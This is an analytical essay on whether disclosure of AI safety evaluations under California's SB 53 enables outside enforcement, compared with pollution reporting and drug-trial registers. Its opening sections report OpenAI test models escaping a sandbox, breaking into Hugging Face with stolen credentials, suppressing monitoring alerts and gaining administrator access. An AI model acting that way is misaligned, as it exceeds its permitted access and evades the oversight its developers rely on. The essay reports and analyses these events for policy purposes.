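In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no connection to the internet. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models used stolen credentials and another unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July.

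Critics immediately compared the attack with OpenAI's published thresholds. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several who thought the models had reached Critical, the threshold at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston said "a plain reading" supported this, but conceded that the definition of Critical refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not be severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer *Fortune*'s questions about the rating. It said it was conducting a review and would publish a technical report.

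Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said that misalignment safeguards were necessary only for models with long-range autonomy. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked by themselves for days, so he asked where the safeguards were now. The attack makes OpenAI's February defence very hard to use for the newer models. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, because different models carried it out.

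SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The Act requires a report of loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the attack was a computer break-in. Property damage would have to pass the Act's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk. Fortune (2026) describes the law more broadly, as requiring a report when unauthorised access or loss of control leads to "injuries or damages".

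The remaining possibility is the rule about models that deceive their developer, which requires no actual harm but doesn't cover deception that a test was meant to provoke. That exclusion might not apply, because OpenAI had set a hacking test that didn't include breaking out of the sandbox. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw doesn't deceive anyone. An official could answer that only with evidence that the agents had also hidden their actions from OpenAI's monitors.

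Even when the Act requires a report, the public would learn little from it, because incident reports are exempt from records requests. People found out about this attack because the companies disclosed it and journalists had sources. According to Fortune, OpenAI itself argued in August that the rules should go further than reporting.

Other states didn't need SB 53 to begin asking questions within weeks, because OpenAI's announcement and a leak had given them enough information to start. On 4 August several attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). Their footnotes cite press coverage, including a Reuters story in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI had not noticed the hacking for a week. On 24 August Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena demanding that OpenAI respond to an investigation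 into its oversight and safeguards, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

### California v. OpenAI

California's challenge went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times, or October, according to IBTimes UK. He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The filing is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the suit.

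The complaint makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and allows the state to add 100 more later.

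Press accounts make it possible to trace many of the allegations to a source:

- **The attack itself.** OpenAI had disclosed it and published technical and independent reports about it.
- **An official demand.** The figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from what OpenAI told the attorney general's office. It counts OpenAI's own reports of incidents, not confirmed attacks on other companies.
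- **OpenAI's research.** Besides the October report on agents that could suppress monitoring alerts, the complaint cites research from a month later in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press.
- **OpenAI's public assurances.** According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state says OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while telling the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. The state also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

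The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

These five outlets don't mention SB 53 in their coverage or attribute any allegation to a system card or safety framework. The penalty also suggests that California did not sue directly under SB 53, because the state asks for the Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 per violation rather than SB 53's much higher maximum. The complaint could still rely on SB 53 for its unfair competition claim, and the attorney general has the power to add a direct SB 53 claim later.

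If he did, he might be able to use a sentence from OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework*. In a table of security measures, OpenAI states, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Restricted egress means that a model can't freely connect to the outside world. Two months after OpenAI published that sentence, its agents broke out of a sandbox and reached the internet. OpenAI would have good answers. The sentence describes a default that may well have been in place, it appears in a passage about insider threats, and the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. The 80 incidents could matter more than the July attack, because a company that had already lost control of its agents many times by May would find it harder to show that an unqualified assurance about sandboxing was reasonable.

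OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that California was targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Both sides therefore use OpenAI's publications as evidence. The state cites the company's research to show that OpenAI knew its agents were hard to control, and OpenAI cites its reports to show that it has been open about the problem.

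The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The office told the Los Angeles Times that the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. Even an official with a subpoena may have to go to court to get a complete account.

### The nonprofits' suit

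Four days before California filed, on 12 November, a group of nonprofits sued five AI developers. The nonprofits want to freeze the development of new models, according to Boston 25 News. That would be far more drastic than any remedy in SB 53, whose penalties let a developer keep selling its model.

The nonprofits' claimed injury is the diversion of their resources, which they can show from their own budgets and timesheets without any disclosure by the developers. To win an injunction, they would also need evidence that the developers' practices are unlawful, unfair or deceptive. Published evaluations would be an obvious source, because they show what each company knew about its models and when. But a judge might think the legislature should decide whether to freeze a whole line of research.

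### Suits over harm to users

Most of the other cases concern what ChatGPT said to the people who used it. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. According to PPC Land, the complaint has ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General alleges that children have become addicted to a tool that feigns compassion to collect their data, and that the harm comes from a rush to win the AI race despite known dangers.

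By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. The states say the chatbot hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI has replied that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. AFP reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who carried out a mass school shooting.

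Individual users have brought similar claims. In June 2026 Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) combined defective design, failure to warn and negligence with a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) also names Altman as a defendant. Both plaintiffs filed in San Francisco Superior Court.

Developers publish some evaluations that no law requires, and at least one family has used them in a lawsuit. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued over his conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on the model GPT-4o. SB 53 doesn't cover harm of this kind. The parents' main evidence is the conversations, which they had without OpenAI's help.

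The Raines' complaint also cites two of OpenAI's test results. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions correctly when testers sent single messages. In the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 73.5% in the same category on a harder test set that included longer conversations. The Raines argue that the single-message tests did not reflect how people really use a chatbot, where the danger can build up over many messages.

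This is a good use of a published evaluation. Nobody outside OpenAI could easily have produced the second figure, and the comparison makes a technical criticism simple enough for a jury. But OpenAI explains in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that it built these tests around cases its models were not yet handling well, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o gave dangerous answers to about a quarter of people who asked about self-harm.

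Another limit is that OpenAI published the figure four months after Adam Raine died, so it can't by itself show that OpenAI knew about the weakness when he was using the model. It is better evidence that a more realistic test was possible. The Raines would need internal documents to show that OpenAI could have run one earlier and chose not to. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says that he got around its safeguards in breach of its terms of use.

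Other plaintiffs may soon have more of this material. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes sections on users under 18 and on mental-health conversations with simulated users. SB 53 doesn't require either section, so OpenAI could drop both from its next card if it decided they helped plaintiffs too much.

### Where the evidence came from

Of these challenges, only the Midas Project's September allegation depended on a document that a developer wrote to comply with SB 53. In February, the group relied on a framework and a kind of system card that OpenAI had been publishing before the law existed. The lawsuits with the most at stake drew on an attack, answers to an official demand, reports that OpenAI chose to publish, or the plaintiffs' own records.

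| Source of the key facts | Challenge | Latest step reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mandated disclosure: the *Frontier Governance Framework*, compared with system cards | Midas Project on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Allegation, September 2026; OpenAI says it complied |
| Documents that OpenAI published voluntarily before SB 53 covered them | Midas Project on GPT-5.3-Codex | Allegation, February 2026; OpenAI says it complied |
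| Published frameworks and test scores | Midas Project on Google and xAI | Public criticism; both companies defended their releases |
| Incident and press leaks | Multistate letter led by Iowa | Letter sent, 4 August 2026 |
| Incident | Alabama's investigation | Subpoena announced, 24 August 2026 |
| Incident, official demand and voluntary disclosure | *California v. OpenAI* | Suit filed, 16 November 2026 |
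| Plaintiffs' own records, for the injury they claim | Nonprofits' suit against five developers | Suit filed, 12 November 2026 |
| Alleged harm to users | Florida's suit | Suit filed, 1 June 2026 |
| The family's own records and voluntary disclosure | *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suit filed, August 2025; OpenAI denies causing the death |

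## Evidence from pollution reporting

The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's documents with the company's promises, but it could take the result only to the press. American environmental groups compare factories' pollution reports with legal limits, and the Clean Water Act lets them sue over violations. Another federal programme, the Toxics Release Inventory, requires companies to publish what they release but does not limit the amount. Both regimes rely on companies' own figures, so comparing them helps show what a limit and a right to sue add to disclosure.

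### How a Clean Water Act suit works

A factory needs a permit to discharge waste into American rivers, lakes or coastal waters, and the permit sets numerical limits on particular pollutants. The factory samples its own wastewater and sends the results in discharge monitoring reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the state agency that issued the permit. The reports are public, and whoever signs one certifies its accuracy under penalty of law.

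*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, a suit over a hazardous-waste incinerator in South Carolina, shows how outsiders use these reports. According to *Water and Wetlands*, an account by SCELP, the nonprofit law firm that pursued the case, the suit began in early 1992 with a review of the state agency's records. The records indicated that Laidlaw, the incinerator's owner, had been putting illegal amounts of mercury into the North Tyger River for years and that the state had not responded.

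The reviewer then had to compare the reports with the permit. At that time the permit limited mercury to a daily average of 1.3 parts per billion, according to the Department of Justice's brief in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services*. A reported figure above 1.3 was a violation, whether or not Laidlaw had been careless. The reviewer could find violations without doing any chemistry or having access to the plant.

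Before suing, citizens must give the company, the EPA and the state 60 days' notice, which gives the company time to comply and the government time to bring its own case. Citizens can't sue while an agency is "diligently" prosecuting the same violations. Laidlaw tried to take advantage of this rule. It invited the state to sue, drafted the state's lawsuit, paid the filing fee, and settled for $100,000 just before the notice period ended, according to CP&DR's *Clean Water Act*. *Issues Raised by Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (Pierce 2001) describes a seven-day hearing on whether the state had prosecuted diligently. The judge ruled that it had not and let the citizens continue.

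The complaint must allege in good faith that the violations are continuing or likely to recur. Citizens can ask for an injunction and for penalties, which go to the US Treasury.

The judge found that Laidlaw had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times and committed more than 400 monitoring violations and more than 500 reporting violations (Los Angeles Times, 2000). He set the penalty at $405,800, or about $830 for each mercury violation. Laidlaw had saved more than $1 million by breaking its permit, so the penalty alone didn't remove the profit. But the judge also said Laidlaw would have to pay many of the legal bills of the groups that sued, which makes such suits affordable for a nonprofit.

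Established organisations bring most of the cases that courts and scholars discuss. The Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth, the Chesapeake Bay Foundation and the Atlantic States Legal Foundation were plaintiffs in cases that shaped this area of law. Individual neighbours usually appear as members of such organisations who can testify about how the pollution affects them.

### Whether a company can disown its reports

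A company that has reported a violation might later say that its own test was wrong. Union Oil did so after the Sierra Club used reports from the company's refinery on San Francisco Bay to allege 76 violations between 1979 and 1983.

After a five-day trial, the judge excused all 76 alleged violations. He blamed about 50 on unusually heavy rain. He found that 13 weren't real violations, in some cases because of errors in sampling or analysis, and he excused the rest as minor human errors among many acceptable readings. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Company of California* (1987), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed him on 74 of them and sent the other two back for him to decide whether they had happened.

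Seven violations turned on sampling error. The court held that when a company's reports show a violation, the company "may not impeach its own reports by showing sampling error". It gave three main reasons:

- Congress wanted enforcement to depend on narrow questions of fact, and arguments over each sample would take up countless hours of litigation.
- Citizen groups would take a considerable risk whenever they sued, because the company might hold information, unavailable to them, that made its public reports meaningless.
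- The defence would reward companies for sloppy laboratory work.

Under the ruling, the public report is enough to prove a violation. A group with the report and the permit knows before it sues that it can prove its main facts, which removes much of the uncertainty plaintiffs normally face before discovery. The rule is harsh on a company whose sample was wrong, but the company controls the sampling and can do it more carefully.

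The reports also led the Sierra Club to other evidence. The group asked to add to its case violations that Union Oil had never reported, and it accused the company of concealing some of them. The appeals court allowed most of these additions, partly because they rested on facts in Union Oil's own records and so could not have surprised the company.

In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that citizens can't sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that are wholly in the past. It then told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling for the Sierra Club. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Co. of California* (1988), the Ninth Circuit reinstated its judgment, including the rule on sampling error, but held that Union Oil would be liable only if the Sierra Club proved that violations were continuing or likely to continue. The trial court, the Northern District of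 California, then held that a violation is ongoing if it recurs and the company has not completely eliminated the cause.

### Standing, and how a company escaped a suit over late reports

Even when a statute authorizes a lawsuit, a plaintiff in federal court must have standing under Article III of the US Constitution. This requires that she has suffered or is about to suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a court order is likely to remedy it (redressability).

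*Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) shows how the redressability requirement can defeat a suit over disclosure. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires companies to file annual forms on the hazardous chemicals they keep and the toxic ones they release, and allows "any person" to sue a company that fails to file. A small Chicago manufacturer had filed nothing since the first deadline in 1988. In 1995 an environmental group gave it the required 60 days' notice, and the company filed all the overdue forms. The EPA chose not to act, and the group sued when the 60 days ended.

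The Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, because nothing that the group had asked for would remedy an injury from the late filing:

- A declaration that the company had broken the law was worthless, since nobody disputed it.
- Penalties of up to $25,000 a day would go to the Treasury, not to the group.
- Repayment of the group's costs couldn't help, because a plaintiff can't create standing by suing for the cost of suing.
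- An order for inspections and copies of future reports would guard only against future violations, and the group had not alleged that any were likely.

All nine justices agreed that the suit failed, but they disagreed about why. Justice Stevens would have dismissed it because he read the statute as excluding past violations. He also argued that punishing a wrongdoer can remedy an injury even if the money goes to the government, and pointed out that private people once brought criminal prosecutions on that basis. His view seems more realistic about why people sue polluters. Under the majority's rule, a company could hide its chemicals from its neighbours for seven years, then end their lawsuit by filing the forms after the warning letter arrived.

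The decision nearly ended the Laidlaw case too. Laidlaw had started complying after the suit began, and a federal appeals court ruled that penalties payable to the government could no longer help the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court reversed in 2000 by seven votes to two. It reasoned that Laidlaw's violations were still going on when the groups sued, so the threat of penalties could deter further pollution, which would benefit the people who lived nearby.

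The trial judge had found no proof that the mercury harmed the river, but the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs only needed to show an injury to themselves. It was enough that neighbours had stopped using the river because of reasonable concerns about pollution. The Federalist Society's *Standing on the Shoulders of Scrap* objects that this makes standing depend on a plaintiff's subjective fears. Johnston (2000), in *Standing and Mootness After Laidlaw*, considers the same part of the decision a major victory for environmental plaintiffs. Without it, citizens might have had to prove that each reported violation harmed the environment.

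The Court in *Steel Co.* did not decide whether being denied information is itself an injury. Three months later, in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), it held that voters could be injured by not getting information that election law required an organisation to publish. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made this argument harder to use by requiring people who had received required information in the wrong format to show some adverse consequence. A plaintiff who sues in federal court over a missing report is therefore best placed if the report is still missing and she can say what she would have used it for.

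These limits apply only in federal courts. California's courts follow the state's own standing rules, so *Steel Co.* would matter most for a future federal AI law that let citizens sue.

### Publishing emissions without a limit

The release forms that the Chicago company failed to file supply data to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of toxic emissions by plant and by chemical. Graham and Miller (2001) recount in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* that neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest when Congress was considering the inventory. Publishing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits and strict penalties.

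A plant that honestly reports an enormous release has complied with the reporting law. Citizens can sue over a missing form, but the inventory sets no limit on releases for them to enforce. If publication changes what the plant does, the pressure has to come from outside the inventory, such as from investors, neighbours, customers, the press or other regulations.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied the first public release of the data, in June 1989. The higher a company's figures were, the more likely newspapers were to write about its pollution. Hamilton also ran an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return that its usual relationship to the market would predict:

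abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β come from the share's past returns. If a share normally moves in step with the market, and it falls 0.2% on a day when the market rises 0.5%, its abnormal return is −0.7%. Hamilton found that companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns on the day of publication, losing an average of $4.1 million in share value.

In *Information as Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the inventory was published later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. This is the best direct evidence that publishing the inventory changed companies' behaviour through its effect on investors, but there are two good reasons to doubt it.

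The statistical evidence in both studies may be weaker than it appears. Bui and Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, report that earlier work by Bui questioned how the studies had calculated their margins of error. For oil companies that filed reports, she found only small negative returns, and only at the first announcement. These returns did not differ significantly from those of oil companies that filed no reports. A later event study, *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013), found that investors' reactions varied by industry.

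The companies that lost most on the stock market may also have had the most pollution that was cheap to cut. In Massachusetts, Bui and Mayer found that each extra pound of emissions reported in an area in 1987 was associated with a further fall of about 0.76 pounds by 1992, in a calculation that did not use share prices. Some of this pattern could come from errors in the 1987 figures, because an area whose emissions were overstated that year would appear to improve once they were counted correctly.

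Bui and Mayer mainly asked whether neighbours valued the information. They matched the inventory to house prices in 247 Massachusetts ZIP codes, 137 of which had reported emissions in 1987. Their price indexes used repeat sales of the same houses, from a file of more than 135,000 pairs of sales. By studying changes in price, they avoided mistaking the effect of a permanently unattractive location for the effect of pollution.

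Neither the first publication of the emissions data nor later cuts in emissions had a significant effect on house prices. Bui and Mayer ruled out, at 95% confidence, a price rise of more than 0.5% from even unusually large cuts. The result held in places with high newspaper readership. Emissions also fell no faster where residents seemed better able to organise, for example because more of them had degrees or were registered to vote. These findings are strong evidence against the idea that informed communities forced the plants to clean up.

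House prices very close to a plant may still respond to disclosure. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland studied what happened after the EPA extended the inventory to several other heavily polluting industries in 1998. News coverage of the new data lowered prices within half a mile of the largest emitters, but not further away. A ZIP code is too large an area to show such a local effect.

### Why a reported fall may not be a real one

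The inventory's reputation rests on a 46% fall, between 1988 and 1999, in reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, credits the programme with a significant voluntary reduction beyond what other laws required. Graham and Miller examined what lay behind the total and found that the decline was more complicated.

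Companies reported releasing less, but the toxic waste they produced rose by 5% between 1991 and 1999. They recycled or treated most of it and released about a tenth. Manufacturing output grew by 48% over the same period, so waste per unit of output fell considerably.

Some changes in pollution had causes unrelated to publicity. Three pulp and paper plants accounted for 40% of the fall in discharges to surface water. One had closed, one had cut production because demand was weak, and one had installed new equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA. Air emissions fell by 61%, but the Clean Air Act of 1990 had introduced new controls on many of the same chemicals. Releases on land rose in the mid-1990s because a large metal recycler raised its prices and its customers switched to landfill.

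The reporting rules also allow reported releases to fall when actual pollution doesn't. A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. If a plant processes 26,000 pounds one year and 24,000 the next, and releases 5,000 pounds each year, its reported release drops from 5,000 pounds to zero. A plant can also lower its reported releases by switching to a chemical that isn't on the reporting list, or by changing how it estimates its emissions, since the law accepts reasonable estimates and doesn't require new measurements.

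The first year's figures are especially suspect. In Bui and Mayer's national totals, releases fell from 16.3 billion pounds in 1987 to 5.7 billion in 1988. Factories are very unlikely to have cut their releases by two-thirds in a year, so much of that fall probably came from changes in what they counted and how. Graham and Miller's 46% figure excludes that year.

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the air emissions that companies reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. When companies reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops. Monitors also pick up chemicals from other sources, so a mismatch doesn't prove that any one company lied.

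Their other test used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many naturally occurring sets of numbers. The share of numbers that begin with the digit d is about:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of such numbers begin with 1, and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who invent or guess numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. For lead and nitric acid, the monitors' readings followed the expected pattern, but the companies' reports did not. Dishonesty, rounding and crude estimation can all cause this, and any of them would make the reports less reliable.

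Even so, outsiders were able to use the inventory. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where people could enter their ZIP code and see nearby polluters. It cost about $450,000 to set up. Graham and Miller report that the president of the chemical manufacturers' association almost immediately warned its members that they would have to make further cuts. Environmental Defense could build the site because thousands of plants had reported in the same units on the same form. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) studied 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions. Both examples suggest that the effect of disclosure depends heavily on who is available to pass the information on.

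### Drinking-water reports mailed to customers

Tap water reports are a better-supported example of disclosure changing conduct. The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act required water suppliers to send customers an annual report of the contaminants they had found and any rules they had broken. Suppliers that serve at least 10,000 people must mail the report. States can let smaller suppliers publish it in a newspaper or use other means.

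Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used this difference in *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), which covers 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that requiring larger suppliers to mail reports reduced those suppliers' total violations by 30–44% and their more serious health violations by 40–57%, without customers having to sue.

Several features may explain why this disclosure worked better than the Toxics Release Inventory seems to have. People received the report without having to look for it, and it concerned water that they and their children drank. They could also see from it whether the supplier had broken a legal limit, so they didn't have to judge how much of a contaminant was too much.

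Bennear and Olmstead measured violations of binding standards, so their study shows that publicity can make an existing limit more effective, but not that it can replace one. Suppliers also test their own water, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in how they sampled it.

### How AI evaluations compare

Outsiders were most successful in court when they could compare a reported number with a binding limit and had the right to sue. Disclosures about AI evaluations under California's SB 53 have few of these features.

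| Feature | Clean Water Act reports | Toxics Release Inventory | AI evaluations under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Yes | Yes, often estimates | Only if the developer chooses |
| Common units and methods | Yes | Common units, varying methods | No |
| Binding limit | Yes, from a regulator | No | Only what the developer writes into its own framework |
| How often | At intervals set in the permit | Every year | When the developer releases or substantially modifies a model |
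| Who can enforce the law | Government and citizens | Government and citizens, over the reporting only | Attorney general |

The dispute over xAI's limit on lying is the closest any AI dispute has come to a permit violation. xAI said the limit didn't cover its coding model. Union Oil had tried a similar defence, arguing that oil on the water near its monitoring station was not oil on San Pablo Bay. It lost because the permit covered all "waters of the state". A regulator had written that permit and had no reason to leave gaps in it for Union Oil, whereas an AI developer writes its own limit and can make the exceptions as broad as it likes.

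An AI developer can also change the limits in its own framework whenever it wants, as long as it publishes and justifies the change. By contrast, the Ninth Circuit refused to read a rainstorm exception into Union Oil's permit because the company should have asked the regulator for one before anyone sued.

SB 53 could become more like the Clean Water Act without new legislation if developers put numerical thresholds in their frameworks, which the attorney general could then enforce. Developers have little reason to do this voluntarily. A legislature could instead require a few standard tests, set the thresholds itself, and let citizens sue over violations. A right to sue would add the least on its own, because citizens would be enforcing promises as vague as "appropriate mitigations".

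The analogy with water pollution has two serious weaknesses. Competent laboratories should find similar mercury levels in the same river sample, but a model's score depends heavily on how the testers set up the test. A legislature that set a numerical limit today might therefore affect how tests are run more than how dangerous models are. Mercury is also harmful in itself, whereas a high score on a hacking test measures what a model could do, and the harm depends on safeguards and on who uses the model.

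These differences make it harder to justify a rule like the one in *Union Oil*. A refinery that reports too much mercury can take better samples next month. Under such a rule, a developer that reported an alarming score could not explain that the test was badly designed, and it might respond by running fewer tests. SB 53 contains no such rule, so a court would probably treat a bad result as strong evidence that the developer could still try to explain.

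Standing would also be difficult in federal court. Laidlaw's neighbours lived near a particular river and had stopped using it. The dangers that SB 53 covers could affect almost anyone, so one person would struggle to show an injury of her own before a disaster happens. A hospital whose network a model had already attacked could show injury much more easily. A developer that had omitted a report could publish it after receiving notice, as the Chicago manufacturer did. Timing might help plaintiffs if a developer had released a model in breach of a safety threshold, because the violation would continue for as long as the model was on sale.

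Without lawsuits, AI disclosure has to work through the channels that the Toxics Release Inventory relied on. Falling share prices can put pressure only on publicly traded developers. Customers are a doubtful source of pressure because the people harmed are often not the people who buy the product, as Bui and Mayer argue about pollution. A software company that pays for a coding model bears little of the risk that a stranger will use the same model to attack a power grid.

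One advantage in AI is that there are only a few large developers to watch. A small watchdog group can read every system card that the leading AI companies publish, whereas no group could closely read all the reports that about 23,000 facilities sent to the Toxics Release Inventory in 1999. If the cards used the same tests and units, the group could also build a comparison website like Scorecard, probably at lower cost.

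## Evidence from drug trials and vehicle defects

Drug trials and vehicle defects offer the closest available test of what outsiders can do with technical disclosures such as AI safety evaluations. Drug trial results, vehicle defect files and AI safety evaluations all take training to interpret, whereas anyone can compare a mercury reading with the limit in a permit. In all three industries, the company also holds most of the evidence about its own product and loses money if that evidence is bad.

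### The GlaxoSmithKline register

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in the United States as Paxil. The press had obtained a confidential GSK memo that recommended managing the release of data from a trial in which the drug did not help adolescents, to limit the commercial damage. *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register* (Dyer, 2004) reports that Spitzer alleged "repeated and persistent fraud" and accused GSK of suppressing data from at least four trials in adolescents. No federal law then required companies to publish trial results, so he sued under a general New York law against fraud in business.

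GSK settled in August for $2.5 million and agreed to keep a public online register of its trials for ten years. CMAJ (2004) reported that the register had to summarise every trial GSK sponsored from 27 December 2000 onward, including side effects, mid-trial changes of method and early terminations. GSK also had to add older trials if their results were likely to matter to a doctor's judgment, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results*.

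GSK's spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the data in posters, letters to doctors and meetings, and was settling to avoid the cost of litigation. The New York Attorney General's settlement document confirms that GSK had announced a register two weeks after Spitzer sued. The settlement required GSK to follow through on that announcement.

### What two outsiders found in it

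Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and his colleague Kathy Wolski used the register to study another GSK drug, rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia. It had been on the market since 1999 because it lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Its early trials were too small to show whether it prevented heart attacks or caused them. Annual sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006 (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*).

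*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many trials. Nissen and Wolski screened 116 trials and kept 48 that lasted more than 24 weeks and had a suitable comparison group. They then dropped six in which nobody had a heart attack or died of a cardiovascular cause. They found 35 of the remaining 42 through GSK's register, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal. Five came from documents on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website, and two were large published trials.

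The 42 trials differed so much that their combined totals are misleading. Overall, 86 of the 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone had heart attacks (0.55%), compared with 72 of the 12,283 on other treatments or a placebo (0.59%), which makes rosiglitazone look slightly safer. But one of the two large trials, ADOPT, followed patients for years, so it recorded many heart attacks, and it had about twice as many patients on other drugs as on rosiglitazone.

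Nissen and Wolski avoided this problem by making the comparison inside each trial before combining the results. Let O be the number of heart attacks among a trial's rosiglitazone patients, and E the number to expect if the drug made no difference. E is the trial's total number of heart attacks multiplied by the share of its patients who took rosiglitazone. V, the variance, measures how far O would stray from E by chance. The method, named after the statistician Richard Peto, then gives an odds ratio (OR):

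ln(OR) = Σ(O − E) / ΣV

In ADOPT, 27 of 1,456 patients on rosiglitazone and 41 of 2,895 on other drugs had heart attacks. The expected number on rosiglitazone, E, is therefore 68 × 1,456 / 4,351 ≈ 22.8, so O − E is about 4.2. The variance, V, is about 14.9, and 4.2 / 14.9 ≈ 0.28, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.33. Heart attacks were more common on rosiglitazone than on other drugs in ADOPT, even though the pooled totals showed the opposite.

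Across all the trials, the odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). When an event is rare, an odds ratio approximates the ratio of the two risks, so the risk of heart attack was about 43% higher, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98%. The odds ratio for death from cardiovascular causes was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74), which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

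According to Patient Care Online, Nissen told a diabetes conference in 2007 that these data came to light only because the settlement made GSK publish them. GSK and the FDA already had most of the evidence. *Setting the RECORD Straight* (Nissen, 2010) quotes an internal email in which GSK's director of research wrote that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had reached comparable estimates of the increased risk, from 30% to 43%. The FDA knew of the risk privately but had not issued a public warning about heart attacks before an outsider published an estimate.

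### Effects on regulators, sales and lawsuits

The analysis appeared in May 2007 and led to an FDA safety alert and congressional hearings. In July an FDA advisory board voted 20 to 3 that the evidence indicated an increased risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this drug class. Later that year the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. In 2010 European regulators suspended the drug, and the FDA began restricting it. American patients could eventually get it only from specialty mail-order pharmacies.

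As Wallach and colleagues describe, American use of rosiglitazone fell rapidly after the 2007 warnings, and the drug has since left the market in most countries. Patients sued, and from 2007 a federal court in Philadelphia handled many of the cases together. In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to failing to report certain safety data about the drug to the FDA, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered paroxetine and other drugs. Prosecutors had subpoenas and whistleblowers, so not much of the plea can be attributed to the register. The register's contribution to the loss of sales is much clearer, because the warnings came so soon after the analysis.

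### Why the conclusion stayed in dispute

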